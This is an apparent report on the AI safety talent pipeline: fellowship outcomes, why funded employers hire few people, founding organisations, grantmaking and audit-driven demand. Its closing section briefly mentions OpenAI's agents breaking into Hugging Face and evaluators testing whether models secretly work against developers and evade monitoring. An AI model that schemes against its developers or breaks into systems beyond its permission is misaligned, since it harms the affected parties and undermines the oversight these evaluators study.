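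Visas limit where people can look for work. Half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, and the programme accepts all nationalities, but the jobs are less open. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the 16 fellows who completed a survey near the end of the spring 2024 extension raised visa or location problems, including a lack of research communities in countries such as India. Britain allowed some of them to do independent research in London for up to six months, whereas the United States typically limited visits to three months. Of the 36 fellows in the extension, 16 worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons.

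Some fellows who worked remotely felt isolated after the main programme ended. Later, those without collaborators or funding typically felt stuck and didn't do their best work. MATS treats unemployment among its alumni as a serious risk to their well-being and as "a partial failure of our offboarding processes". It found that several had made few backup plans, and it has considered offering regular career coaching and identifying people at risk earlier. Coaching would help people who have applied to the wrong places, but it wouldn't increase the number of positions.

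Experienced people may also get discouraging advice. Juliana, a commenter with more than 20 years in public health, wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She replied that public health staff constantly make decisions under great uncertainty. This is one person's account, but if such views are common, they could drive away people with the senior experience that employers say they lack.

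### Are the people who leave a loss?

Training people takes money and mentors' time. At the rates for winter 2027, MATS spends $43,200 on each fellow's stipend and computing. That comes to $54,000 for each fellow who ends up in the field if 80 per cent do, and $120,000 if the share is 36 per cent, the survey's lower bound. Housing, travel and staff would raise both figures.

The field also loses knowledge. In the spring 2024 group, new fellows spent several weeks longer than necessary on a project because nobody had introduced them to the earlier fellow whose work they were extending, even though that fellow was still in the alumni network. When a researcher leaves the field completely, the unpublished part of a project, including whatever didn't work, is usually lost.

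More hopefully, the training is useful in other jobs. Careers advisers often recommend technical safety partly because people with machine learning skills can also work in computer security, advise policymakers, or earn enough to donate. Programmes take a similar view. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* counts influential work in industry, academia and government as a success, though its evidence includes testimonials from just 12 fellows. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that much of the work of controlling AI will fall to people in ordinary jobs, a hospital engineer who spent three months testing models could be more useful than another applicant for a research post.

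People who take jobs outside AI safety can also return to the field later. Fellows on the extension worried that the leading companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Someone who spends those years at a bank or a software company may gain the experience that safety employers can't find in candidates. A job in ordinary industry is therefore a more promising second choice than it looks in an alumni survey, where it counts as a failure.

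But that depends on whether people stay interested and whether anyone keeps in touch with them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* raises the question of who will hold the expertise that the field can't absorb, and whether the field will have any influence over its use. A graduate who joins a capabilities team might make its models safer, or might mainly speed up their improvement. Without records of what people do after they leave, it is fair to regard a few years in industry as a delay and a permanent move to unrelated work as mostly a loss, while a move to capabilities could be worse than a loss.

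### What a better study would measure

A good study would start from a complete list of everyone who began a programme, including people who dropped out, and check on all of them after six months, one year and three years. For each person it would record:

- whether they have a dedicated safety role, some safety duties or none
- whether the work is paid, who pays for it and when the money runs out
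- the type of employer, with safety and capabilities posts at frontier companies kept separate
- months without income, and any job refused because of a visa
- if they have left the field, what they do now and whether they would return

Tracing even a few of the people who don't reply would make the estimate much more precise. Suppose MATS had picked 30 of its 85 silent alumni at random in 2024, traced all of them, and found 15 working in the field. The estimate for all alumni would then be (56 + 42.5) ÷ 157, or 63 per cent, give or take about ten points, compared with a range of 36 to 90 per cent without the tracing. The work would take one person perhaps a week.

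It is harder to find out how many would have entered the field anyway, which Clay calls the "Golden Egg". One evaluation of an introductory alignment course from 2022 found that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 per cent, an increase of 105 people, but attributed only about 20 of them directly to the course.

The people MATS nearly accepted are a natural comparison group for those it accepted. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 applicants and put 63 on a waiting list. If 70 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second worked in AI safety two years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. Part of that difference would reflect selection, because mentors had ranked the first group higher, and anyone admitted from the waiting list would have to be analysed separately. One cohort would be too small to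 detect an effect of five percentage points, but several cohorts together might be enough.

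## Why employers that have money do not hire more people

In February 2026, a forum user named Nick asked 80,000 Hours, the careers charity whose job board lists many AI safety jobs, why urgent problems supposedly need more people when strong candidates can't find work. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026), he wrote that every new opening on the board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He accepted that some employers lacked money, but said others had plenty and still created few jobs. To him, these looked like ordinary businesses that already had enough staff. He also cited a figure of $600,000 for one senior person's pay at a safety nonprofit, and asked whether paying a little less would let such an employer hire a couple more strong researchers.

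Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied the same day with two reasons. Many applicants with great credentials lack the particular skills a job requires or the "context", meaning familiarity with AI safety, its people and its debates. An organisation may also need more people but not have enough managers to take them on. Barnes thought Nick underestimated how hard it is to coordinate a growing staff.

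Nick was not persuaded. He answered that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick the one who needs the least help, but that applicants can then fairly conclude there is no shortage. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the COVID pandemic, they hired fast and trained people who didn't quite fit. He also asked why funders don't spend more on middle management, onboarding and training if the real shortage is of managers.

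The comparison with the pandemic is the weaker part of this argument. A software company that doubles its engineering staff can tell from its sales whether the new people are worth their salaries, but a safety organisation may not know for years whether a new team's research was useful. Ula Zarosa, a commenter who has worked at several charities in the movement, added that an organisation that hires too many people can spend more than its work is worth. But Nick's question about managers is a good one, because Barnes's own explanation implies that it is wrong to ask for "more people".

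Other commenters focused more on the advertising. One compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over a city but runs out after 50 customers. The commenter suggested that the owner could keep advertising but should mention the limit. Zarosa doubted that anyone could word such a warning without putting off the few people employers most need. In another thread, an 80,000 Hours staff member similarly argued against telling doubtful candidates to stay away, because some people, including women and members of ethnic minorities, are more likely to rule themselves out even if they would be excellent. The same person recalled a hiring round with around 500 applicants, but guessed that many of the 715 jobs then on the job board attracted few or no applicants from the movement.

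Some employers have no money to spare. One commenter on *Is there a structural mismatch between EA-aligned talent and opportunities?* (10jwahl, January 2026) suspected that a lack of funding often explains the shortage of positions. It is harder to explain why employers that have money don't hire more people.

### What hiring managers report

The 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 mostly support Barnes. Interviewees said the field had many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even where money was available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffered. Employers therefore became extremely selective and looked for people who could work on their own and contribute immediately.

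Technical employers mainly wanted what MATS Research calls Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. They wanted Iterators who needed little help, even though this sounds like a junior job. Demand was also growing for Amplifiers, who manage projects and help researchers get more done. In policy work, interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, for example which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive. People learn much of this only by working in government.

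One person conducted and analysed all 23 interviews, and MATS Research chose the organisations. MATS also trains junior researchers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they are to place, which makes that finding more believable. It has more to gain from its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. When a commenter asked how well the predictions in its previous report, from 2024, had held up, MATS Research replied that it hadn't formally checked.

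Two other groups of employers gave similar answers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggled most to find people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, adds that a few impressive projects can be enough to show this. Some employers may have spoken to both BlueDot and MATS Research.

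*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the 38 leaders found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes tells job hunters that they don't need ten years' experience, and that one to three years plus a short course or fellowship can be enough. This advice excludes technical research, the main subject of the MATS interviews, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the demand for senior people.

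METR, the nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, is the clearest case of an employer with more money than suitable candidates. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had around 35 employees at the time and offered salaries of up to $503,000. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. If a researcher costs $700,000 a year including overheads, those commitments would pay for about 100 researchers for a year, though METR also needs money for computing.

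METR can find good people, but fewer than it could pay. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates", along with donations, for a series of hires, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors. But McAleese had already counted 31 technical staff there in September 2025, so the total had probably not grown much.

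METR's salaries also suggest an answer to Nick's question about senior pay. If supervisors are scarce, an employer that cuts a senior researcher's salary to hire two juniors may lose the senior researcher and have nobody to supervise the juniors.

### Why a team runs out of room

A team of five senior researchers who can supervise two juniors each has room for ten juniors. If all ten places have just been filled, and a junior needs three years before she can supervise anyone else, the team can't take another junior in that time unless one leaves.

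An experienced researcher, however, takes up none of the ten places and, once settled in, can supervise two juniors. So the same team may advertise a vacancy, reject hundreds of capable juniors and honestly complain that it can't find anyone.

After three years, if everyone stays, the ten juniors become supervisors. The team then has 15 seniors and room for 30 juniors. More generally, if every place is filled and the seniors stay, the yearly growth rate is:

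(1 + k × p)^(1/T) − 1

Here k is the number of juniors per senior, p is the share of juniors who go on to supervise others, and T is the number of years that takes.

| Juniors per senior | Share who become supervisors | Yearly growth if it takes 3 years | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | half | 26% | 15% |
| 2 | all | 44% | 25% |
| 4 | half | 44% | 25% |

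Nobody has published these numbers for AI safety. The field's actual growth, somewhere between 17 and 40 per cent a year, falls within the table's range, but that range is so wide that this proves little. The table is more useful for comparing remedies. For example, if half the juniors become supervisors after three years, doubling the number of juniors each senior can supervise raises growth from 26 to 44 per cent a year.

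Research managers can help with that by taking over planning, feedback and much of the day-to-day supervision. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so employers have more candidates to choose from. This supports Nick's argument that employers with money should invest in management. But the review also describes research managers as particularly hard to find, so an employer can't solve the problem this year just by spending money.

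The shortage of supervision also explains why employers rely so heavily on references. Imagine 100 good applicants, of whom five could work independently. An interview correctly passes four of the five but also passes 10 per cent of the other 95:

4 ÷ (4 + 9.5) = 30 per cent

Seven in ten people who pass will therefore need more supervision than the team can give. If checking with a trusted colleague cuts the mistaken passes from 10 to 2 per cent, the share of those passing who can work independently rises to 68 per cent. An ordinary academic reference can't do this because, as an interviewee told MATS Research, "every professor says their students are brilliant". It is reasonable for each employer to want a reference from somebody whose standards they know, but this shuts out applicants who have never worked with anyone the employer trusts.

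Some interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many people as current fellowships do but would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering judgement, speed, communication and independence. Both ideas would help employers fill their existing places with the right people, though neither would create more supervisors.

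### 670 applications for one post

The 2026 interview study in which participants called entering AI safety their most complicated career change gives more of the applicants' side. It is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked in recruitment and training.

One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Estimates of the time employers spend on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading all 670 would take about 6 to 56 hours. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who appeared ready for the next stage. Even so, posts stayed open for months, and interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

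One of the professionals went through an eight-stage hiring process that lasted eight months and included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer was unfamiliar with the work they had submitted. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying.

One employer found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. This supports Barnes's point about fit, since there are fewer strong applicants than strong applications. It also means that an employer who spends 30 seconds on a CV will reject some very good people.

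The sample is small and self-selected. It consists of eighteen applicants, most of whom the writers found through their earlier article, and seven people on the employers' side. The writers also didn't separate people who had found a job from those still looking. The 670 applications and the eight-month process are single cases, so they don't show how common such cases are.

The most detailed individual account is *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), in which a freelance web designer describes six months of treating her paid work "like a side project". She took courses, followed the advice of careers advisers and did unpaid design work for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the other's entire website. People kept telling her that the field needed her skills, and the two organisations evidently had work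 for a designer, but by June she had promising leads and no paid contract.

### Caution

A shortage of supervisors can't fully explain why these employers don't hire more people. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although some receive thousands of applications. The paper relied on figures that were unpublished at the time. If they are right, either few applicants are good enough or the programmes are too cautious.

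Whether careful hiring is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad hire does. Suppose extra interviews and tests add five months to each hiring round and reduce the chance of a bad hire from 30 to 20 per cent. Over ten rounds, the employer avoids one bad hire but leaves posts empty for an extra 50 months. The delay is worthwhile only if one bad hire does more damage than losing about four years of somebody's work. This could happen if, for instance, a new employee leaks a company's secrets and the company stops sharing its models with the employer. It seems unlikely for the manager of a small team.

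A bad hire is riskier for a small organisation than for a large one, because one person is a tenth of a ten-person team. One commenter on Nick's post quoted a Google executive who in 2013 preferred bright, curious recruits to deep experts. Another replied that Google could take chances because it had almost 50,000 employees at the time. However, a commenter on the 2026 interviews who had worked in closely regulated financial firms said that those firms treat bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts empty.

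Another form of caution is to attract as many applicants as possible in the hope of finding the best one. A commenter on Nick's post argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be almost as good. As a rough check, suppose ability follows a bell curve. The best of 670 people would then be, on average, about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than the best of 67. But employers can't see ability directly. If their selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the gain falls to 0.38 of a standard deviation, about the difference between an average worker and one at the 65th percentile.

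The additional applications improve the appointment slightly and require very little from the employer. The applicants do most of the extra work. If a complete application takes four hours, the additional 603 people spend about 2,400 hours between them, which is more than a full working year for one person. Each employer therefore has a reason to keep its advert open to everyone, even though the field as a whole would probably do better with smaller rounds.

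### Narrow screening

Another criticism is that employers reject good candidates for coming from outside the community. Drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, Alex Parry commented on Nick's post that people with a couple of years in effective altruism jobs can beat candidates who have held much more responsible posts elsewhere. Some readers downvoted his comment, but the 2026 interviews give it some support. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations admitted that they found outside credentials hard to judge.

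Employers have reasons to look for commitment and context. A commenter on Marais's account pointed out that somebody with a long history in the movement is less likely to leave for a better-paid job. But the commenter also thought a web designer or personnel manager was unlikely to go on to do capabilities work, and that employers expect an extreme amount of proof of commitment from such people.

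How much context matters depends on how fast newcomers can acquire it. In *AI safety is maturing*, an interview study of organisations hiring for operations and management, several participants suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most such posts in weeks. If so, employers who insist on context are rejecting people who could soon acquire it. One reader was "pretty skeptical" that this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. If that much mentoring is needed, hiring an experienced outsider also takes up scarce supervision, and employers screen narrowly partly because they have too little of it.

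Sometimes employers recruit from a small circle because they can't find a good way to describe the person they want. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, told another commenter on Marais's account that "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people, while "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests an applicant's self-confidence. He thought asking trusted acquaintances for recommendations was a good method, but it meant he didn't hire from outside his circle.

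### Too many researchers, too few managers

The training programmes may also be producing people with the wrong skills. Research fellowships have room for thousands of people a year, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds few programmes for generalists, who in this field usually do operations, recruitment or programme management. The fellowships select for research skills, so a good office manager will rarely get in, and without a fellowship lacks the experience employers look for.

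Some operations jobs are easier to fill than others. Employers can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside AI safety, but programme managers often need to know the field. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff need both that knowledge and years of experience. The review describes the available candidates as mostly junior people who are committed to the cause and senior people who aren't. The 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours also had trouble finding chiefs of staff.

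An unfilled operations post can also hold back research. If five senior researchers each spend a quarter of their week on contracts, payroll and recruitment, the organisation loses the equivalent of 1.25 full-time researchers. Hiring someone to do this work would give the senior researchers time to supervise perhaps two or three more juniors. This may be one of the more useful hires for an employer with spare money.

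The shortage isn't universal. The leader of a small, established research organisation said in *AI safety is maturing* that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because it had recently found the right person through a recommendation. The evidence in the spring review is also limited. Its author had been around AI safety for only four months, and warns that most of the sections rely heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, so the review can't independently confirm the MATS interviews.

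Training more managers would take time, but it wouldn't need to start with beginners, because many of the professionals in the 2026 interviews already had the management or operations experience that employers say is scarce. For management and operations posts, narrow screening and excessive caution look like better explanations than a general lack of senior people. The shortage of supervisors is a more convincing explanation for technical research, since somebody with 20 years in law or communications can't supervise experiments on a neural network.

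### AI tools and junior posts

Employers who spoke to MATS Research expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features by themselves. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

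AI tools could reduce junior hiring in two ways. A senior researcher may give an experiment to an agent that costs a few dollars an hour instead of to a junior. Juniors who miss faults in AI-written code also need more checking, so each senior can supervise fewer of them. But agents might help juniors learn faster, or answer the simple questions that now interrupt their supervisors. The interviews don't show which effect is larger.

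The problem is older than capable AI tools, so they can't be its original cause, though they may be making junior posts scarcer now. In 2017 and 2018, when AI could barely write a working program, the typical leader of an effective altruism organisation said in surveys that they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire. Yet the same organisations were hiring slowly and turning away candidates who seemed qualified.

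### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All five explanations predict many applicants and few hires, so counting applications can't distinguish between them. Records from as few as 20 or 30 employers could, if they covered the right things.

| Explanation | What the records would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Employers hire more juniors soon after they gain a senior researcher or research manager, and rarely leave supervisory places empty |
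| Excessive caution | Second-choice candidates perform about as well as first choices, and longer hiring processes don't lead to better appointments |
| Narrow screening | Outsiders who get in perform as well after a year as insiders with similar professional experience |
| Training aimed at the wrong posts | Operations and management posts stay open much longer than research posts at the same employers |
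| AI tools replacing juniors | Junior adverts fall fastest in teams that use AI agents most, while senior adverts hold steady |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the reasons may differ between a nonprofit with ten staff and a company with thousands. An experiment would give stronger evidence on screening. Employers could remove mentions of community events and fellowships from some applicants' CVs before assessing them, give every applicant the same work test, and see whether their usual screening rejects people who do well on it.

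One organisation that lists jobs at charities has published something close to the measure needed for open posts. It listed roughly 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers had to re-advertise 18 per cent of the high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. However, the organisation counted posts that need scarce skills as high-impact, which explains some of the difference, and many of the employers seem to have been animal charities. AI safety employers could calculate the same rate for each kind of post from their own old adverts.

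## Attempts to create more posts

The tables in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* list 1,093 posts, of which 438 (40 per cent) are at organisations that opened in 2023 or later. Founding organisations has therefore been one way to add posts. Donors can also fund existing employers to hire more people, and laws or public pledges can commit AI companies to outside checks, which need staff.

### The case for more founders

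In the late 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations and training programmes, and too much to researchers and prolific writers. He describes the post as mostly "hot takes" and discloses that he is a founder.

His main evidence is a gap between growth rates. The number of people applying to be MATS mentors was growing 1.5-fold each year and the number of would-be fellows faster still, while the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. The copy of *AI safety undervalues founders* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for fellows. If applications grow 1.8-fold each year and working researchers 1.25-fold, the number of applicants per researcher triples in three years:

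(1.8 ÷ 1.25)³ = 3.0

Kidd would like the field to be 10 to 100 times as large in eight years, which requires growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year. Growth of 25 per cent a year would make it only six times as large. He doubts that existing employers can close the gap by adding a few people at a time.

Kidd gives several reasons for the shortage of founders. Researchers usually get better pay than founders and easier access to offices and advisers. People who worry about catastrophes also tend to dislike risk, and founding an organisation is risky. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, partly because of concerns raised in an influential 2022 memo that rapid expansion would lower the field's quality. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations and careers advisers to present founding as a normal career.

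The longest reply came from a commenter with years of experience assessing grants, who favours more new organisations but found Kidd's arguments weak. The commenter wrote that if the aim is only to add people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could absorb plenty, though the results might be bad. A business that makes something useless loses its customers, but a safety nonprofit gets no such warning, so its founder has to understand the problem unusually well. The commenter expected that young people urged to found something would often end up selling AI companies training environments only loosely related to safety. Kidd knew of two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become profitable and that more such start-ups would follow.

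Another commenter helped run recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020, hoping that each person persuaded would do years of useful work. The clearest effect was that one participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

Most of these objections concern the value of the new posts, but one also concerns their number. A commenter struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, and existing teams need experienced people as supervisors. If a senior researcher leaves a team that can't replace her, and the team can't keep the two juniors she supervised, her new organisation must employ more than three people before it adds any posts overall. Most new organisations seem to be larger than that, as the 27 to 30 technical ones that opened from 2023 to 2025 averaged eight or nine staff.

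### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research in 2023 after taking part in MATS. Apollo tests whether AI models scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its first recruitment notice, *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* (2023), Apollo named eight people, including Hobbhahn, and said it planned to make two to four offers for the team that tests models. By July 2026 it listed about 37 staff: 27 technical, four in policy and governance, and the rest in management and operations.

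Growing from eight people to 37 in three years works out at 67 per cent a year, well above the field's rate, though a small organisation can achieve a high percentage by hiring a few people. Only three of the original eight were still on the list, so departures had created vacancies too. METR grew similarly at first, from Beth Barnes alone in 2022 to 20 employees by early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

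Apollo Research started with philanthropic funding, including a grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In December 2024 Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had hired five people in six months and that its first-choice candidates had accepted all of its offers. At that time, Apollo was limited more by money than by a lack of candidates. Its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising, and it still lacked donors who would commit millions of dollars a year.

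Apollo Research has since found another source of income. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can sell products and take investment. It reported fast-growing demand for its research and tests, and set up a separate team to build tools for monitoring AI agents. An organisation that sells monitoring software doesn't have to persuade a foundation to pay for each new engineer, but it does have to satisfy its customers, who will probably include the labs whose models it tests.

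Apollo's growth has not produced many posts for beginners outside research. *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* advertised London posts for researchers, software engineers and someone to run tests on new models every couple of weeks, with a January 2026 deadline. The organisation expected to recruit for research, policy and national security later in the year, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

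### Incubators and survival

Incubators give founders advice, contacts and sometimes money. Those for AI safety include Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures. Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch at least seven organisations, including Transluce, which studies and tests AI systems, and Goodfire, which already had about 29 technical staff in 2025. Kidd's main critic was pessimistic about the seven and offered to let a panel judge them after five years.

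Other programmes sometimes produce founders as a by-product. MATS reports that 10 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 have founded safety organisations. That would be up to 35 people, though the figure may be affected by the same missing replies as the programme's employment figures. Apart Research had held 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants by November 2025. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* (2025), it lists one founder among its successes. It also reports 30 placements at other organisations, but those people filled existing posts.

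The share of new organisations that survive is unknown. One rough estimate from spring 2026 is that founders start AI safety organisations at a rate in the low tens a year, and that somewhat fewer survive. McAleese's technical list contains only three closures among about 70 organisations, but this is weak evidence that start-ups usually survive. Two of the three, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, dated from 2000 and 2005, and a web search in 2025 could easily miss a two-person group that opened in 2023 and ran out of money a year later.

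A founder who starts in early 2027 might employ five to ten people by the end of 2028. Apollo and METR grew faster, but both are exceptional, and people write about them because they succeeded. New organisations probably fail most often because funders don't renew their grants or their founders can't recruit. An organisation can also keep growing while its work drifts towards whatever customers or funders want, which makes its posts less valuable for safety.

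### More grant money

Grants can add posts sooner than founders can, if somebody has time to assess the applications. In 2026 Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million and there are 45 grantmakers, each is responsible for an average of nearly $7 million a year. They have to find good projects, check applicants' claims, judge research that may not show results for years, and decide whether to renew earlier grants.

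Hazell reports that the teams are so stretched that promising opportunities go unfunded. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, says that when it isn't doing something people would like, this is often because nobody there has had time to think about it. An employer that needs a grant to hire a good candidate may therefore lose the candidate while a foundation with plenty of money is still reading the grant application.

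Hiring more grantmakers is difficult because the people best able to judge research could often contribute more by doing or supervising it. Foundations therefore tend to choose committed but inexperienced staff. Critics complain that some people who fund political advocacy have never done any. But Hazell's first full-time job in AI safety was at Coefficient Giving, so newcomers can learn the work. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same time. At that pace, the shortage of grantmakers could ease considerably within two years, unless donations grow just as fast.

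The field also depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and its own position leads it to avoid whole groups of projects. An applicant in one of those groups has few other places to go. Suppose the foundation supplies 60 per cent of the money and cuts its grants by a quarter. The field loses 15 per cent of its philanthropic funding, and all the other donors together would have to give 37.5 per cent more to replace it:

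15 ÷ 40 = 37.5 per cent

New donors were appearing by late 2026. METR's $71 million of commitments is the clearest sign, and Anthropic's staff could be a much larger source of money. The company filed for a share sale in October, and many employees own shares. Companies that go public usually stop staff from selling for some months, so a large part of any donations might not arrive before the second half of 2027. How much employees will give to AI safety, and through whom, isn't settled. Distributing an extra $300 million a year would require either another 45 grantmakers at the present workload or larger, less carefully checked grants.

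Donations from Anthropic's staff would reduce the reliance on Coefficient Giving but create a dependence on the new donors. An organization that evaluates Anthropic's models might hesitate to publish a damaging report if its donors' remaining wealth consisted of Anthropic shares. One commenter on Kidd's post considered the dominant view at Coefficient Giving to be close to Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's staff wouldn't necessarily fund the projects that Coefficient Giving refuses.

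A grant can create a post within a few months if an organisation has already chosen a candidate and has a supervisor for her. But short grants lead to short contracts, as they do in universities, so if donations surge in 2027, many of the posts they fund could expire in 2029.

### Audits required by law

Independent audits may be a more durable source of demand. Illinois's SB 315 calls for yearly independent audits of AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 would set up a register of AI auditors. The register wouldn't oblige anyone to buy an audit, and by itself it would create only a few administrative posts, which wouldn't count as safety roles. It could still help companies find auditors and make it easier to complain about bad ones.

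The number of posts that yearly audits create depends on what the auditors have to do. If they mainly compare a company's conduct with its written safety procedures, accountants, lawyers and security auditors could do most of the work after some training in how AI companies operate. Testing the models or judging whether the procedures are adequate is clearly safety work, and it needs people with research experience. Checking compliance also counts as safety work if the procedures limit serious harm, but an auditor who spends two months a year on AI companies and the other ten on banks doesn't hold a dedicated safety role.

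For five developers, an audit by six people over four months would take:

5 × 6 × 4/12 = 10 FTE a year

A year-round team of 20 at each developer would bring the total to 100. Auditing firms would probably start hiring in 2027 to be ready for 2028. If such a law fails, the most likely reason is weak standards, which would let a company comply by buying the cheapest acceptable report. The law could also be delayed, or a federal law could override the state laws.

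### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for some time and can look at how it trains and uses its models, not just test a finished product. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an external auditor or evaluator, as described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

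Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first, and that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the work. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds the length of some of them.

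| Evaluator | Company | Task | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Follow how models are trained, built and deployed, and speak to staff | – |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | six people, four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | – |
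| Transluce | OpenAI | Check the quality and coverage of alignment tests | six weeks, with about eight more planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inside of models during training to find and fix faults | – |

All of this is safety work by this report's definition. Goodfire's part is less independent, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

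The pilots create few jobs. Apollo's six people contribute 6 × 4/12, or 2 full-time equivalents (FTE). If the other three evaluators at OpenAI each supplied as much, the total would be 8 FTE, and existing staff could do much of the work. A permanent arrangement with two teams of six at each of five developers, working all year, would need 60 people, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the posts the whole field has recently added in a year.

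Evaluators now have more work than they can do. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More staff would clearly have helped with the analysis.

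Few recent fellowship graduates could lead such an investigation, because the leader must be able to read unfamiliar training code, design a test and argue with the company's engineers about the result. Fellows could run experiments and check transcripts under a leader like this, so the work would create junior posts only where evaluators have enough senior staff. A consulting firm like Accenture can quickly move hundreds of engineers and auditors onto a project, but most of them will know little about misaligned models at first.

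Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Accenture spent $200 million a year, half of it on safety staff who cost $500,000 each, it would employ 200 of them. That is more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is known to have, so the figure is somewhat doubtful. The money may also cover computing, products and relabeled existing staff.

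The terms of access could limit the value and number of the posts. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's team may talk to, and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. None of the four tasks is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the agreements a first phase, and its protocols cover disputes, publication and cooling-off periods for evaluators with conflicts of interest. The cooling-off periods are sensible, but they may further shrink the small pool of qualified people.

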